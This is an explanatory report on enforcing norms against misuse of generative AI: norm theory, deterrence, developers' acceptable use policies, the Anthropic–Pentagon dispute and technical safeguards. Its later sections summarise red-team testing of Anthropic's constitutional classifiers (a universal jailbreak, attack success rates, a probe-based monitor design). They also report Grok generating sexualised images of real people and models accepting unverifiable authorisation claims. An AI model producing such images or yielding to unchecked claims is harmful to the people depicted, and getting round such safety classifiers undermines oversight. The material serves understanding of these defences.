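# Preventing AI systems from being used in ways that violate social norms: enforcement mechanisms and their limits

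## What does it mean to enforce a social norm on the use of AI?

Some people use generative AI systems, which produce text, images, sound and video, in ways that their societies condemn. They make sexual images of classmates without their consent, imitate the voice of a victim's relative to ask for money, commit other frauds, or hand in AI-written essays as their own. This is usually called misuse, which means a person's use of an AI system in a way that breaks a law, a developer's rules or a widely held social norm. AI systems that pursue their own goals raise a different problem. The companies that train models, the businesses that build products on them, social media platforms, regulators and courts each police part of this misuse, and one model may reach the public through thousands of products in many countries.

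### Norms, contract terms and crimes

In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm by what people expect of one another. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it applies to a certain kind of situation, and prefer to follow it on the condition that they expect enough others to follow it (the empirical expectation) and believe that enough others think they ought to follow it too (the normative expectation). For some people, the preference also depends on believing that those others may punish them for breaking the rule.

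Bicchieri uses the prisoner's dilemma to show how holding a norm changes a person's choice. In a classroom version, a teacher grades two students on a curve and forbids AI. A narrowly selfish student would most like to be the only one using AI, then for neither to use it, then for both to use it, and would least like to be the only one working unaided. That student will use AI whatever the other does. A student who holds the norm would most like neither to use AI, and next for both to use it, so the choice depends on what that student expects the other to do. A norm of this kind can collapse because expectations change, even if nobody changes their mind about right and wrong. Bicchieri suggests that norms about private behaviour may last a long time, because nobody observes the breaches, and then decay quickly once people learn how common the breaches are.

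Passing off AI work as one's own is the standard example of breaking a social norm on AI use, but it is unclear how firmly the norm holds. TechRadar's *Half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI* reports a survey of 7,200 adults in the United States, Europe and Latin America by the vendor Use.AI. In the survey, 69% thought people could present AI material as their own if they had written the prompt and approved the result, while 54% wanted AI-based work clearly marked. These results deserve some caution because a vendor ran the survey, and because it asked respondents what they believe themselves, whereas a norm depends on what they think everyone else believes. Still, a rule is hard to enforce when people are this divided over it.

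A contract term binds users because they accepted it. Developers list forbidden uses in an acceptable use policy, and users who breach it typically lose their accounts. OpenAI treats scams and covert influence operations as violations of its usage policies and bans the accounts behind them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024.

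A crime is a breach of a rule that the state backs with formal punishment. For example, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made it a US federal crime to publish AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude images of an identifiable person who did not consent (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*).

One act can break a law, a company's terms and a social norm at once, as a fake nude of a colleague usually does, or it can break only one of them. A legislature can amend a statute and a company can rewrite its terms, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) points out that nobody has a similarly simple way to change a norm on purpose. Norms also have no officials to enforce them. When people enforce a norm at all, Bicchieri writes, they use gossip, open censure or ostracism. So anyone who wants to enforce a norm on a large scale mostly works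 through contract terms and laws, and hopes that these change what people expect of each other. Curl and Rozenshtein think laws can do this, because punishing certain uses of AI signals which uses violate shared norms.

### Who can see a misuse, and who can stop it

Seven kinds of actor have some control over how people use a model. They differ in what they know and in what they can refuse to provide.

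| Actor | What it can see | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, which trains the model | Requests and outputs on its own service; little once others run the model | Abilities it chooses not to build in; access to its service |
| Host, which runs or distributes other developers' models | Who rents the computers or keeps an account; often not what the model produces | Computing power; a place in its catalogue |
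| Deployer, which puts the model to use, often in a product | Its customers, their requests and the setting | The feature; the customer's account |
| Online platform, which carries content to an audience | The post, its spread and the complaints about it; often not the tool behind it | Distribution; the right to post |
| User | The purpose, the intended audience and whether anyone consented | The request itself; publication |
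| Regulator | What companies report and what complaints or inspections turn up | Permission to sell, where the law requires it; money, through fines |
| Court | The evidence that the parties bring | Money or liberty, after a judgment |

One company can appear in several rows. Google trains the Gemini models, sells an app built on them and rents out cloud computing, so it sees more than a company with only one of those businesses.

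The user knows most of the facts that determine whether a use is wrong, and everyone else has to infer them, which can be hard. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* series describes a criminal scam network that the company found using ChatGPT. Some of the conversations mentioned detention, escape attempts and the legal position of people whom traffickers had forced to work in scam operations. OpenAI banned the accounts, but it could not tell from the conversations what any individual's circumstances were, and some of the users may have been trafficking victims themselves.

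Misuse can also involve several companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes operators who combine the company's models with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes with other developers' models at different stages of the same job. A developer may therefore see only a request to polish marketing copy, and not the fraud the copy serves. Platforms, conversely, often cannot tell whether a transaction involved AI, as Curl and Rozenshtein point out.

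### The four steps of enforcement

To punish a misuse, someone has to state the rule, detect the breach, identify who did it and impose a consequence, and each step depends on the one before it.

*It's OK Because* (2026), an interview study of 20 college students that also drew on their chat logs, written work and course syllabi, suggests that even stating a rule about AI use is difficult. Expectations about AI could be found in at least five places: what the teacher intended, what the formal policy said, how the student read it, the student's own private policy, and what the student did. Wherever these differed, students could reinterpret a questionable use as an acceptable one. Even a perfect detector would not help a teacher much in such cases, since the student can reply that the rule never covered that use.

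Detection fails when the breach is private. Bicchieri observes that people who obey a norm only for fear of sanctions will stop obeying it where they can hide what they do, so people can support a norm in public and often break it in private. Much AI use can be hidden in this way, because an essay or a photograph need not show how its maker produced it.

Detecting a violation does not identify the person responsible. A platform may be certain that an image breaks its rules and have no idea who made it. Curl and Rozenshtein list automatically opened anonymous accounts, traffic routed through foreign servers, and encryption as ordinary ways to hide. Once the enforcer has identified someone, it also needs power over them, and a court in one country may have none over a fraudster in another. A regulator also needs a legal mandate, technical staff and a budget. Without these, nobody acts on the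 results of the first three steps.

### When does the threat of punishment deter?

The economist Gary Becker supplied the standard way to think about this. In Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the person could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. Write *Y* for the gain from the offence, *f* for the punishment in money terms, *p* for the probability of conviction and *U* for the utility the person gets from money. The expected utility is then

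*EU* = *p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*).

For someone indifferent to risk, utility is money, and the expression simplifies to *Y* − *pf*. If the alternative is worth nothing, the threat deters the offence when *pf*, the probability of being caught times the penalty, is greater than the gain *Y*.

Suppose a person can make $100 from a fake celebrity endorsement. The platform detects half of such posts, someone identifies the person behind 40% of those, and a penalty follows in half of the identified cases. The probability of punishment is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. With a $500 penalty, the expected cost is $50, so the fraud is still profitable. A perfect detector would only double the probability of punishment to 20%, raising the expected cost to $100, equal to the gain. If nobody can identify the culprit, the probability of punishment is zero, however good the detector and however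 large the fine.

If the penalty is an account ban instead of a fine, and a new account costs $10 in money and trouble, the expected cost of a breach is at most $10, against a gain of $100. A penalty smaller than the gain deters no one, even if the company catches every breach. The ban works better if it arrives before the fraud has earned anything, because the offender then loses the $100 as well as the account. Even so, the offender still profits on average unless the company catches more than about nine in ten attempts in time. A designer who would lose $2,000 worth of saved work and business along with the account faces an expected cost of $200 at a one-in-ten chance of a ban. Bans therefore deter mainly people who have something valuable in their accounts, and professional misusers take care not to. A ban from one service also leaves the offender free to use others. In October 2025 OpenAI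 reported the return of an influence operation, probably of Russian origin, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models.

Offenders seem to respond more to the chance of being caught than to the size of the penalty. If they responded only to *pf*, the product of the two, tripling the fine would deter as much as tripling the chance of being caught, and would cost less. Becker concluded that society would then lose least by catching almost nobody and punishing those few enormously. But *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the US National Institute of Justice, calls the certainty of being caught a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, narrows the point to the certainty of apprehension, as opposed to the severity of what follows. Curl and Rozenshtein conclude that governments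 may get more from investing in monitoring and detection than from raising statutory penalties. That seems right, although the evidence comes from ordinary crime and not from AI misuse.

Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, accepts that deterrence can significantly reduce crime, but notes that studies typically find the effect weak. In one study of drug laws, differences in how people estimated the risk explained about five per cent of the variance, so something other than fear of punishment accounts for most of what people do.

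People follow norms partly because they believe in them. Bicchieri allows that sanctions are irrelevant to some people, because they accept that others are entitled to expect the behaviour. People also often follow norms out of habit, responding automatically to a cue from the situation without deliberating. Becker's condition describes neither case well, which matters particularly for new technology, because people have had little time to form habits about it.

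Shame is harder to place because it affects both *f* and *p*. It adds to *f* because people who use AI are judged for it. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants, which found that people who use AI at work expect others to think them less competent and less motivated, and that others do think so. Shame also changes *p* because people hide their use. For *Stuck in a Spiral*, Hamilton, Nnam and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 computing students at four US universities, who described closing tabs, dimming their screens and switching windows when a professor walked past. They mostly went on using AI. Some felt bad even when their course allowed it, so the feeling did not closely match the rule. Nineteen interviews cannot show how common this is, but they do show how disapproval can lead people to hide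 a practice without reducing it.

### Stopping a use before it happens

Deterrence relies on the consequences of a breach, but an enforcer can also try to make the breach impossible. A developer can train a model to decline certain requests, a deployer can remove a feature, and a legislature can ban a whole product, as the European Union has done with nudification tools, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. One large advantage of prevention over punishment is that nobody needs to know who the user is.

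Prevention matters most where no remedy can undo the harm. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a deepfake (a realistic fake image, recording or video) that goes viral in the last days of an election, and the same holds for intimate images that have already spread around a school. They also observe that developers pay for prevention and usually pass the cost on to customers, while under a system of punishment and compensation the victim bears the harm first and then has to find a lawyer.

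Prevention requires someone to decide in advance which outputs are harmful, which is rarely possible with general-purpose systems. A few outputs are wrong in any setting, above all sexual images of children. Most others can be acceptable or not depending on consent, audience and purpose. An adult may ask for a nude image of herself, but the same image is abusive if her former partner asks for it. A student can use an AI-written essay as a study aid, but submitting it for an exam is deceptive. Someone can use a cloned voice to dub an actor who has agreed to it, or to impersonate the actor and ask the actor's mother for a bank transfer.

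Public opinion follows these distinctions. Gallup found in 2026 that 75% of US adults accept businesses using AI to brainstorm or draft advertisements if they disclose it, and 53% accept AI for the final text, images or video. But 62% reject AI-made people or voices in advertisements even with disclosure. To make an image model apply that judgement, a developer would have to know, when a user requests a face, whether it will appear in an advertisement.

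Curl and Rozenshtein conclude from this that, in general, the further an actor is from the final use, the less precise its tools are. A developer can withhold an ability from everyone at once, but then artists lose it along with harassers. Deployers and platforms are closer to the use and can make finer distinctions, if they have the staff to review individual uses and a reason to do so.

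## Who decides which uses of AI are unacceptable?

Many uses of AI that people object to are legal, so the first written rule against them usually appears in the acceptable use policy of the company that trained the model. Anyone who wants to know which norms AI companies enforce has to start with the uses these policies forbid, because companies cite the policies when they warn users or ban accounts.

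### How the list binds users

An acceptable use policy has legal force because the developer makes it part of a contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover its chatbot Claude, include the policy, and a person agrees to them by using the service. A business that builds a product on Claude also accepts the policy, and Anthropic applies it to that product's customers, many of whom may never have seen it. A developer that lets people download its model often puts its list of prohibited uses in the copyright licence instead.

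*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) distinguishes these policies from model cards and model behaviour policies. A model card describes the uses the developer intended, but it isn't binding. A model behaviour policy governs the model, not the user. For example, developers often train their models to be polite, but they don't forbid users from writing rude letters.

### Thirty policies in 2024

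Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024, looking first in each developer's terms of service, then in the licence of its main model, then in any binding document to which these referred. Klyman went through every policy line by line and wrote down each distinct prohibited use, which produced a list of 127. A second pass recorded, for each developer and each of the 127 uses, whether the policy named that use in nearly the same words. These are some of the most and least common entries:

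| Prohibited use | Policies that name it, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 26 |
| Harassment and abuse | 26 |
| Invasion of privacy | 21 |
| Discrimination | 21 |
| Harm to children, including sexual abuse material | 21 |
| Political content | 9 |
| Medical advice | 8 |
| Weapons | 7 |
| Surveillance | 7 |
| Plagiarism | 4 |

More developers named disinformation in their policies than child sexual abuse material, and Klyman takes this as a sign that some of them respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. That inference is shaky because all 30 policies forbid illegal content, which covers child sexual abuse material without naming it. Much disinformation is legal, so a company that wants to ban it has to name it.

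A little over 40 of the 127 prohibitions concern content that may be illegal. Companies made the other two thirds or so for their own reasons, to cover conduct that legislatures have mostly not regulated.

The lists also differed greatly in length. Anthropic named 69 prohibited uses, OpenAI and Cohere 46 each, Meta 44, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates only 6. To measure how far two developers agreed, Klyman took the share of the 127 uses on which they made the same choice:

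agreement = (uses that both ban + uses that neither bans) ÷ 127.

Anthropic scored below 0.6 with each of the six other developers whose models Amazon's cloud service then distributed. For Cohere, one of the six, this means that its list and Anthropic's differed on at least 51 uses and, given their lengths, shared at most 32. Cohere therefore named at least 14 prohibited uses that Anthropic did not, even though Anthropic had the longest list of all. A cloud company that wanted to honour every supplier's policy would have had to enforce several quite different sets of rules.

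The measure behind these scores errs in both directions. It overstates agreement between companies with short lists. The Technology Innovation Institute named 6 uses and the American company Together named 7, so they would score 0.9 even if they had no prohibition in common. It also understates agreement between companies with long lists, because Klyman counted only near-identical wording, and two companies that ban the same thing in different words may count as disagreeing. Some of the low agreement therefore comes from how lawyers word the policies. The rest comes from real disagreement, mostly about uses on which the public is also divided.

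### Campaigning, sex, weapons and surveillance

In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI were among nine developers, all startups, that banned political content such as campaigning and lobbying. Google, Meta and Amazon had no such ban. Elon Musk's xAI released its Grok-1 model that year with no acceptable use policy, under a standard software licence that restricts no uses.

The companies divided differently over sexual content between adults. Meta prohibited only content related to prostitution or sexual violence. OpenAI prohibited some erotic material and removed part of it from GPT-4's training data. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version that took effect on 12 November 2026, is the strictest. It forbids users to request depictions of sex acts, content about fetishes or erotic chats, with no exception for consenting adults or for fiction. A novelist may not have Claude write an explicit sex scene,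 even though publishing one is legal. Anthropic bans non-consensual intimate imagery in a separate section on cruel and abusive conduct, which makes sense because such imagery has a victim, while a sex scene in a novel normally has none.

In 2024, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic explicitly prohibited weapons uses, while Google did not. Google banned "tracking or monitoring people without their consent", and OpenAI and Anthropic also restricted surveillance. OpenAI had reportedly deleted a line against "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, which made it easier to work with armed forces. Anthropic's current policy forbids using Claude to design weapons, write targeting or fire-control software, track people without their consent, or do predictive policing. But Anthropic may agree to different limits with government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate.

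Klyman had warned about such arrangements. A weapons maker or an intelligence contractor can negotiate private terms, and people who read the published policy may believe a restriction applies when it does not.

The 2024 positions show how far apart the companies started, but they may not describe what OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI forbid today, because companies often rewrite these lists. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, counts the November text as Anthropic's fifth since September 2023.

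### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic once prohibited all lobbying and campaign content. In August 2025 it narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and voter targeting. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) attributes the change to users' complaints that the blanket rule had hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. Rijo compared the November 2026 version with the old one and found that it no longer included a ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". It seems that a campaign may now have Claude write a different letter for each voter, as long as the letters are truthful, the sender is clear and the campaign obtained its data lawfully.

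Reporters disagreed about whether the new rules were stricter or looser. *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (Shanklin, 2026) described the company as tightening its election policy ahead of the US midterms, while Rijo stressed the loosening. Both accounts have some support, since Anthropic wrote more detailed rules against deception but dropped the rule against targeting. The new rules took effect nine days after the midterm vote, so they did not apply to it.

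It is hard to tell how much of this matters in practice. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations on its consumer app concerned elections or voting, and requests that broke its election rules made up about 0.002%, or two in every 100,000. However, Anthropic measured breaches of its own rules with its own tool, and a count like this will also miss people who hide their purpose, who are the people rules against deception are meant to stop.

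Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) adds a section on deceptive campaigns of every kind, political or commercial. The company explains that it had seen state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Rules scattered across four other sections already prohibited this. The new section also names a form of deception that depends on AI itself, in which websites pose as unrelated sources and make the same claims so that search engines and chatbots will repeat them. Here the company applied an old and widely shared norm against deceit to a new technique, which is probably the least controversial thing a private rule-maker can do.

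The ban on cruelty to Claude has much less support. Since November, Anthropic has forbidden "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the ban covers only extreme cases, in which a user is repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research are still allowed. Anthropic enforces the ban with a feature, introduced in August 2025, that lets some Claude models end a conversation.

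People disagree about whether such cruelty harms anyone. Goa reports that the researcher Kyle Fish put the probability that Claude is conscious at 15% in 2025, while Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, and Pope Leo XIV have both rejected the idea that AI could be conscious. The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends* treated the rule as a joke. The rule is also probably not a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, since few people are likely to have particular expectations about how strangers talk to a chatbot. Anthropic can still require users to follow the rule by contract, but it cannot count on friends, colleagues or other companies to disapprove when someone breaks it. The rule may help create the norm, but for now it is a company's view of what decency requires, which users accept as a condition of service.

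### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Individual users mostly have to accept a developer's list of unacceptable uses or go elsewhere. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to make a developer change its list.

Anthropic had been eager to supply the US government. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) describes the company as the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, where officials used them for intelligence analysis and simulation. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

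Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its chronology from a court opinion, traces how the talks broke down. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept. Amodei refused on 26 February, and Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

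Anthropic gives a different reason for each of its two limits. It opposes the use of AI in fully autonomous weapons because it believes AI is not yet reliable enough to use safely in them, which could change as the technology improves. It opposes mass domestic surveillance on principle, because it considers such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights however well the software works. The company denied wanting a say in operational decisions, which it agreed belong to the military, and described its two exceptions as concerning "high-level usage areas".

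The government answered that a supplier should have no such power. Common Dreams quoted Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, who called use for "all lawful purposes" a common-sense request and said that no company would dictate the terms on which the military makes operational decisions. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that filed a brief for the government, makes a constitutional argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

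This last point deserves weight, because an army that depends on a model needs to know that it will work. But it is mainly a reason to buy a different model, and Anthropic never disputed the government's right to do that. A standard of "all lawful purposes" also doesn't fully settle which uses are acceptable, because it relies on existing law, and legislators may not have considered what an AI system could do with data that the state may already lawfully hold.

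Two courts have reached different results, partly because Hegseth acted under two laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and an order that barred military contractors from any business with the company. She called the government's supporting record "slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

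The other designation went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. The majority also rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" falls outside the risks for which the statute allows a blacklisting, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her reading seems more natural, because "supply chain risk" suggests hidden sabotage and not a limit that the seller put in the contract. The majority, though, gave the secretary wide latitude to judge the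 risks of a new technology.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November. For now the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them, while Lin's ruling protects the rest of Anthropic's business. Neither court ordered the company to drop its two limits, but Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

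### China's rules for providers

In China, the state decides much of what counts as unacceptable use before companies write their own policies. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, adopted in July 2023, require providers to stop users from doing anything illegal with a model, if necessary by warning them, limiting functions or suspending the service. Regulatory guidance from February 2024 specifies 31 risks that developers must prohibit, including subverting state power, endangering national security and spreading "false and harmful information".

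Chinese companies pass these rules on to their users. Klyman found that Baidu and DeepSeek both banned content "overthrowing the socialist system" or "damaging the honor and interests of the state", wording that comes from state guidance. Their policies were among the most similar in the study, so a Chinese user who dislikes Baidu's political rules gains little by switching to DeepSeek.

By 2024, the European Union and the United States had asked for much less. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies to regulators and to the firms that build on the models. The voluntary commitments that leading companies made to the White House were similar. Neither required a company to ban any particular use or to enforce its existing bans.

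China's system makes it clear who is responsible for the rules, and companies do not have to define public morality themselves. But it does not bring the rules closer to what people accept. A ban on criticising the state's religious policy, for example, protects the government and is not evidence of what citizens think of each other's conduct. Anthropic forbids its users to identify content for a government to censor, so enforcing a norm that one country imposes on developers can count as misuse under the terms of a developer in another.

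### Should private companies set these rules?

Klyman's main objection to the private system is that developers alone decide what is acceptable and rarely explain how they apply their rules. An earlier post by Klyman under the same title cited a 2023 review of ten leading developers. Three disclosed how they enforced their policies, and two gave users any justification for enforcement decisions. Some of the rules also serve the company's own interests. Over half of the 30 developers forbade customers to use their models to build a competing service, a restriction that is hard to describe as a social norm.

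A handful of companies, most of them in one country, decide for users all over the world which uses of AI are unacceptable. This objection carries little weight against rules on fraud or child abuse, which almost anyone would write much the same way. It is serious where people disagree in good faith, as they do about political persuasion, erotica and weapons.

Defenders of private rules can point out that customers are often free to leave. In 2024 the French company Mistral, like xAI, offered a capable model under a licence with no restrictions on use, and a novelist whose request one chatbot refuses can try another. But the people with the greatest interest in a rule against misuse are often not parties to the contract that contains it. A voter who receives a campaign's tailored letter did not choose the model that wrote it, and a person tracked by a surveillance system did not choose the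 model it uses.

A better reply is that legislatures are slow. Anthropic has published five versions of its policy in a little over three years and gave users five weeks' notice of the latest. Few legislatures could move that fast, partly because they have more people to consult. Anthropic says it revises the policy annually because its models' abilities change and customers give feedback. It has also promised to work with policymakers, outside experts and civil society, but none of them can reject a rule.

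Opinion polls offer a rough test of whether the resulting rules match what the public accepts, although the relevant polls did not cover company rules. Most respondents in the vendor survey that TechRadar reported would let people present AI material as their own if they had prompted and approved it. Anthropic is stricter and forbids users to submit AI-assisted work "without proper permission or attribution". But it has loosened its rules on labelling. Just over half of the same respondents wanted a clear label on AI-based work, while Rijo notes that Anthropic's November policy no longer lists automatically published content among the high-risk uses that need human review and a disclosure of AI. Gallup found that a majority opposed AI-made people or voices in advertisements, even when disclosed, whereas Anthropic forbids fake personas only when they mislead.

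An AI company's rules are sometimes stricter than the public would want and sometimes more lenient, as one would expect when a business writes them with its customers and legal risks in mind. Legislatures can fairly easily prohibit uses that a company allows. All 30 of the policies that Klyman studied forbid illegal uses in general terms, so a new statute against some use of AI becomes part of the contract as soon as it takes effect, without any redrafting by the company.

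## How far can a model be built to refuse misuse?

A written ban on fake nudes does not by itself stop a model from making one, so developers try to build their rules into the product, partly inside the model and partly around it. How well this works depends on what information each safeguard has when a request arrives. Suppose an office worker uploads a picture and types "edit this photo of my colleague". The rest of the request might be to brighten the background for the staff page, put her in swimwear, or remove her clothes.

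### A request to edit a colleague's photo

Before anyone uses a model, its developer can remove material from the training data so that the model never acquires a certain ability, as OpenAI did with part of the erotic material in GPT-4's data. An image model trained without nudes will probably draw them badly. But it will still have learned about swimwear from advertisements and holiday photographs, which is enough for much abuse. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) examined public conversations on X, where xAI's chatbot Grok had limited guardrails, and found about 1,500 in which it produced sexualised images of real people. Only 42.2% of these involved removing clothing or adding nudity, while 54.1% put the person in a sexualised outfit.

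In refusal training, the developer gives the model many example requests with suitable answers and adjusts its parameters until it declines the prohibited requests and answers the rest. The model then extends the pattern to requests that were not among the examples. For instance, it should decline to undress a colleague in a photo but agree to brighten the background. However, this learned tendency can be uneven. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) reports a small test with image models in which refusals depended on the wording of the request and varied by chance between runs of the same training. Refusal training stays in effect wherever the model is run, although people who download an open-weight model can often remove it.

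Developers also write guidelines for the model's behaviour. Anthropic trains Claude to act on the values in a document called a constitution. A deployer can add a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes every conversation. An office software company could write there that users may retouch a colleague's portrait but not change her clothes. It could also have the model ask whether the colleague has agreed, but the model cannot check the answer.

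Models respond inconsistently to claims of authorisation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, finds that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the earlier Claude Opus 5. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) finds the opposite in small models for criminal-law work, which refuse more often when the prompt mentions legal authority, and in both cases the response does not depend on whether the claim is true.

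Safety classifiers are separate models that check the request, the output or both. Checking the output helps when the request is vague, because "make it more fun" can produce an image of someone in a bikini. But classification is difficult even when both the request and the output are available. Fontana and colleagues had a language model examine 50,041 conversations in which Grok had made an image, comparing the original picture with the result where possible. It flagged 2,643 conversations, of which about 1,500 remained after human annotation, so roughly two in five flags were wrong by the study's own standard.

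The company can also leave out a feature. Claude outputs only text, so it cannot return an edited photograph. An image editor could refuse to alter any uploaded photograph that contains a face, or let users change the background but not the body. The company then doesn't need to judge users' intentions, but the limit also blocks harmless edits, such as removing a stain from their own wedding pictures.

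The most important fact about the swimwear edit is whether the colleague agreed to it, and none of these layers has that information. She takes no part in the conversation, and the wording of the request is weak evidence of her wishes. Of the sexualised conversations that Fontana and colleagues identified, 57 used the first person, as if users wanted pictures of themselves, and 1,469 concerned someone else. Anyone can write "me" about another person's photograph, and the person pictured may have agreed in some of the 1,469. The researchers put the abuse at between 2.94% and 3.05% of image conversations, depending on whether those 57 are counted. To settle the question, a company would have to identify the colleague, reach her and ask, which more training of the model would not make possible.

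### How well safety classifiers work

Determined users can sometimes get past refusals, so developers measure how often this happens and the trade-offs of making it rarer. The most detailed published results concern help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers wrote a constitution, which is a list of permitted and prohibited content. It allows help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most strictly controlled chemicals. The researchers then had a language model generate examples of both kinds of content and trained classifiers on them.

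Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of attacks on the safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, but increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic measured refusals on 5,000 random conversations from its app, so the increase was only about 19 conversations. It also offered outsiders rewards for breaking the system, and they found one universal attack, meaning one that works on most prohibited questions in a field.

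Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor. The old system checked requests and answers separately, whereas the new one judges each answer together with the request, since an answer that looks harmless alone may be dangerous in context. To save money, the check has two stages. A linear probe, which is a very simple classifier, monitors every conversation. It takes the numbers that the model computes internally as it writes, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. This costs almost nothing because the model has already computed the numbers. If the total is high enough, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a larger classifier examines the conversation as well. The system then combines the two scores:

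final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

To test this design and three others, Anthropic had people try to get detailed answers to eight prohibited questions. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost, older design = 100 |
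|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate checks | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost has fallen sharply, and Anthropic estimates that the final design adds about 1% to the cost of running the model. The gain in security is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. They found one in 198,000 attempts, compared with about four expected at the older design's rate, which is encouraging but could partly be luck. No tester found an attack on the final design that worked on all eight questions.

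Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in wrongful refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, and two of the alternatives refused less than the final design. So much of the improvement seems to come from how Anthropic trained and adjusted the classifiers rather than from the new design. Some of the refusals in the 0.05% may also have been justified, since the researchers counted every request the system flagged in a month of real traffic.

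These results are weak evidence of how well a classifier could stop fake nudes. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, so a classifier can usually judge them from the text. It can't judge a request for a fake nude that way, because whether the image is acceptable depends on whether the person shown consented.

### Missed misuse against wrongful refusals

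A classifier produces a score, and someone has to choose the score above which the product refuses. A low threshold catches more misuse and blocks more innocent people, who are the false positives. Let *p* be the probability that a request is misuse, *H* the harm from answering a misuser and *C* the loss from refusing an innocent user. Refusing is the better choice when the expected harm of answering is greater than the expected loss from refusing:

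*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*).

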